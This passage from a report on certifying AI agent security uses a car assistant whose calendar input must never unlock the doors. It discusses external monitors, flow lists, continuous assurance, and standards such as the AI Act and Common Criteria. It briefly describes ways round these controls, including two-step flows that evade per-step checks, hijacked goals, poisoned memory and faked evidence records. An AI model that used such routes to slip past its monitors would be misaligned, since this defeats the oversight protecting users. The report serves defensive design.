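Here s is a program, r is the resource it requests, m is the type of access, such as reading or writing, and p gives the isolated part that the program or resource belongs to. S2R is a detailed list of allowed flows for individual programs, and P2P is a short list for whole parts. A flow must be on both lists, so changing the detailed list cannot open a route that the short list forbids. Levin and colleagues explain that a security officer can therefore understand the overall policy from the short list, however complicated the detailed one becomes.

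For the car, the short list would forbid any flow from the calendar to the locks. Developers could add calendar tools every week without affecting that rule. The rule would have to apply to the whole session, because otherwise the model could read from the calendar and write to the locks in two steps that each looked permissible. The published requirements are looser and allow the detailed list to override the short one in some configurations. Levin and colleagues still consider the stricter version a viable default.

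This kind of certificate does not cover changes in what a permitted tool does. If an update makes the departure tool unlock the doors, the monitor will correctly apply its rules and approve a call that violates the certificate's claim about unlocking.

#### Continuous assurance

Continuous assurance links each piece of evidence to what it depends on, and treats the evidence as out of date when any of those things changes. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes such a system for agents that produce software and hardware designs. The system stores each test result with the exact version tested, the policy in force, and the changes that would invalidate the result, such as a new model or tool. It checks the evidence again immediately before an action such as releasing software.

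Koch's system also restricts what each kind of evidence can prove. A software test cannot establish that a person with the right authority approved a release, and a review by a language model cannot count as a review by an independent organisation. One passing test does not outweigh a failed test of the same claim. When a result's dependencies are not fully known, riskier work requires more retesting.

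If the car used this method, an update to the departure tool would invalidate the evidence about that tool's effects but not the proof of the monitor's time limits. The car could disable the tool until someone had tested the new version. This would protect the doors, but if testing ran late, the car might be cold when the owner got in.

The evidence for the method is still limited, because Koch reports tests of the system's own rules and does not claim that the system works better in practice. An attacker who compromised the software that records the versions could make old evidence look current.

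#### Which changes need which review

The three approaches work best together. A laboratory could certify the monitor and the short list of forbidden flows, automatic checks could cover routine updates, and only changes that affect the argument would need a full review.

| Change to the car assistant | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or rewritten prompt | Whether the assistant is still useful; both claims hold for any model |
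| New tool on the calendar connector | Whether the new tool's output stays in calendar sessions |
| Update to the departure tool | All its effects, including what it does when a setting is left out |
| New tool that can affect the locks | The list of routes, and the whole argument for the unlock claim |
| Change to the monitor or its rules | The proofs and adversarial tests for both claims |

The first row shows the biggest difference between an agent and the cars that Feakins and colleagues studied. Their argument depends on the model's behaviour, so a new model would require new evidence. The isolation argument does not rely on the model, so it still holds if the model changes weekly. Someone still has to confirm that each change belongs in the row its developer chose, since an update described as a "rewritten prompt" could also add a new tool.

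### Standards, laws and schemes in late 2026

None of the main texts on agent security sets a test for the unlock claim. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on how to secure agents and measure their security. It had also begun adapting its catalogue of security controls to agents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, so it could help an assessor look for missing routes, but it is not a test that a product can pass or fail.

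The Frontier Model Forum brief recommends limits outside the model, similar to the car's monitor. It doesn't explain how to verify such limits, and it lists the lack of standard benchmarks and attack tests as an open problem.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses in the system, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not require isolation, but a developer could offer proof of it as evidence of compliance. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and later for AI built into regulated products.

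From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to limit their products' attack surface and reduce the effects of incidents, in addition to its existing reporting duties. Some products, including the hypervisors that keep virtual machines separate, will generally need an outside assessment. Such an assessment could cover the sandbox around an agent's tools, but not how text from a tool influences the model.

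Neither EU law would apply these requirements directly to the car assistant, because both leave approved vehicles to vehicle regulation. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. Feakins and colleagues note that its suggestions for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human intent include adversarial testing and stating the desired values. A developer may state those values in a system prompt, which provides no isolation.

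Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. They can also be certified under AIUC-1, a scheme for agents that began in 2025 and combines requirements for the company with attack tests run by outsiders.

| Text or scheme | Does it test isolation? |
|---|---|
| NIST's work on agents | No; it gathers evidence and adapts security controls |
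| OWASP's list | No; it describes risks |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | No; it recommends practices, including limits outside the model |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No set test; isolation could serve as evidence |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No set test for agents; outside assessment for some separation software |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No; it suggests ways to test and guide a model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No; it covers management processes |
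| AIUC-1 | Partly; it tests whether attacks succeed, which is weaker than showing that they cannot |
| Common Criteria | Yes for code, but no agent-specific requirements for the influence of text |

Koch's review of products, standards and research up to 23 September 2026 likewise found many useful components but no public system that combined all the checks he proposes. The review was not exhaustive, and Koch was presenting his own system. An agent developer who wanted a certificate for the unlock claim could probably have a laboratory evaluate the monitor under Common Criteria, but someone would first have to write the requirements.

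### Objections to certifying agents

Critics could argue that a certificate would make people trust an agent too much, and the history of separation kernels gives some support for this. The sec-certs page *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* lists the 2008 product at EAL6+, and Green Hills had announced the evaluation at that level. According to the official report, the product did not technically satisfy any EAL, because the NSA had set a special combination of requirements. The kernel was not necessarily insecure, but a buyer comparing labels would not have learned what the evaluators had checked.

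A certificate with a specific claim, such as "Calendar entries cannot unlock this car", would help because most people can understand it and a researcher can try to disprove it. A broad label such as "Secure AI assistant" could lead an owner to assume that the departure time is right and that the assistant keeps messages private. The certificate should also state the software versions, the assumptions and an expiry date. Some owners will still read only the logo, so a carmaker should not remove other protections, such as an alert when the doors unlock, just because the assistant has a certificate.

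A certificate can also discourage security fixes, since a repaired product is no longer the certified one. When an update to L4Re is not certified, the BSI advises users to ask for recertification and, in the meantime, to examine the update or take other precautions. If the flaw is serious, waiting for recertification could be more dangerous than installing an uncertified fix. A scheme for agents could let developers install emergency fixes immediately if they disabled the affected tools or had the change reviewed within a few days.

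Certification may also favour large companies. Few small developers could afford a three-year evaluation, and a buyer or regulator that demanded one might exclude them from the market. The cost per product would fall if many developers used the same certified monitor. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for tasks such as payments, each with its own proofs and evidence. Developers could reuse that work in a new contract after checking that the modules' conditions still apply and that the modules fit together correctly. The contract would still need some arguments of its own, such as why its terms give the intended protection.

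Even with sharing, developers would still have to pay to assess each product, because they would have to list the routes to its dangerous tools. A flaw in a widely used monitor would also affect every product that relied on it. Even the cheaper process would be hard to justify for a small company whose agent only drafts letters. Requiring a certificate only when an agent can cause serious harm would spare such companies, though a small maker of car or medical assistants would still have to pay for one.
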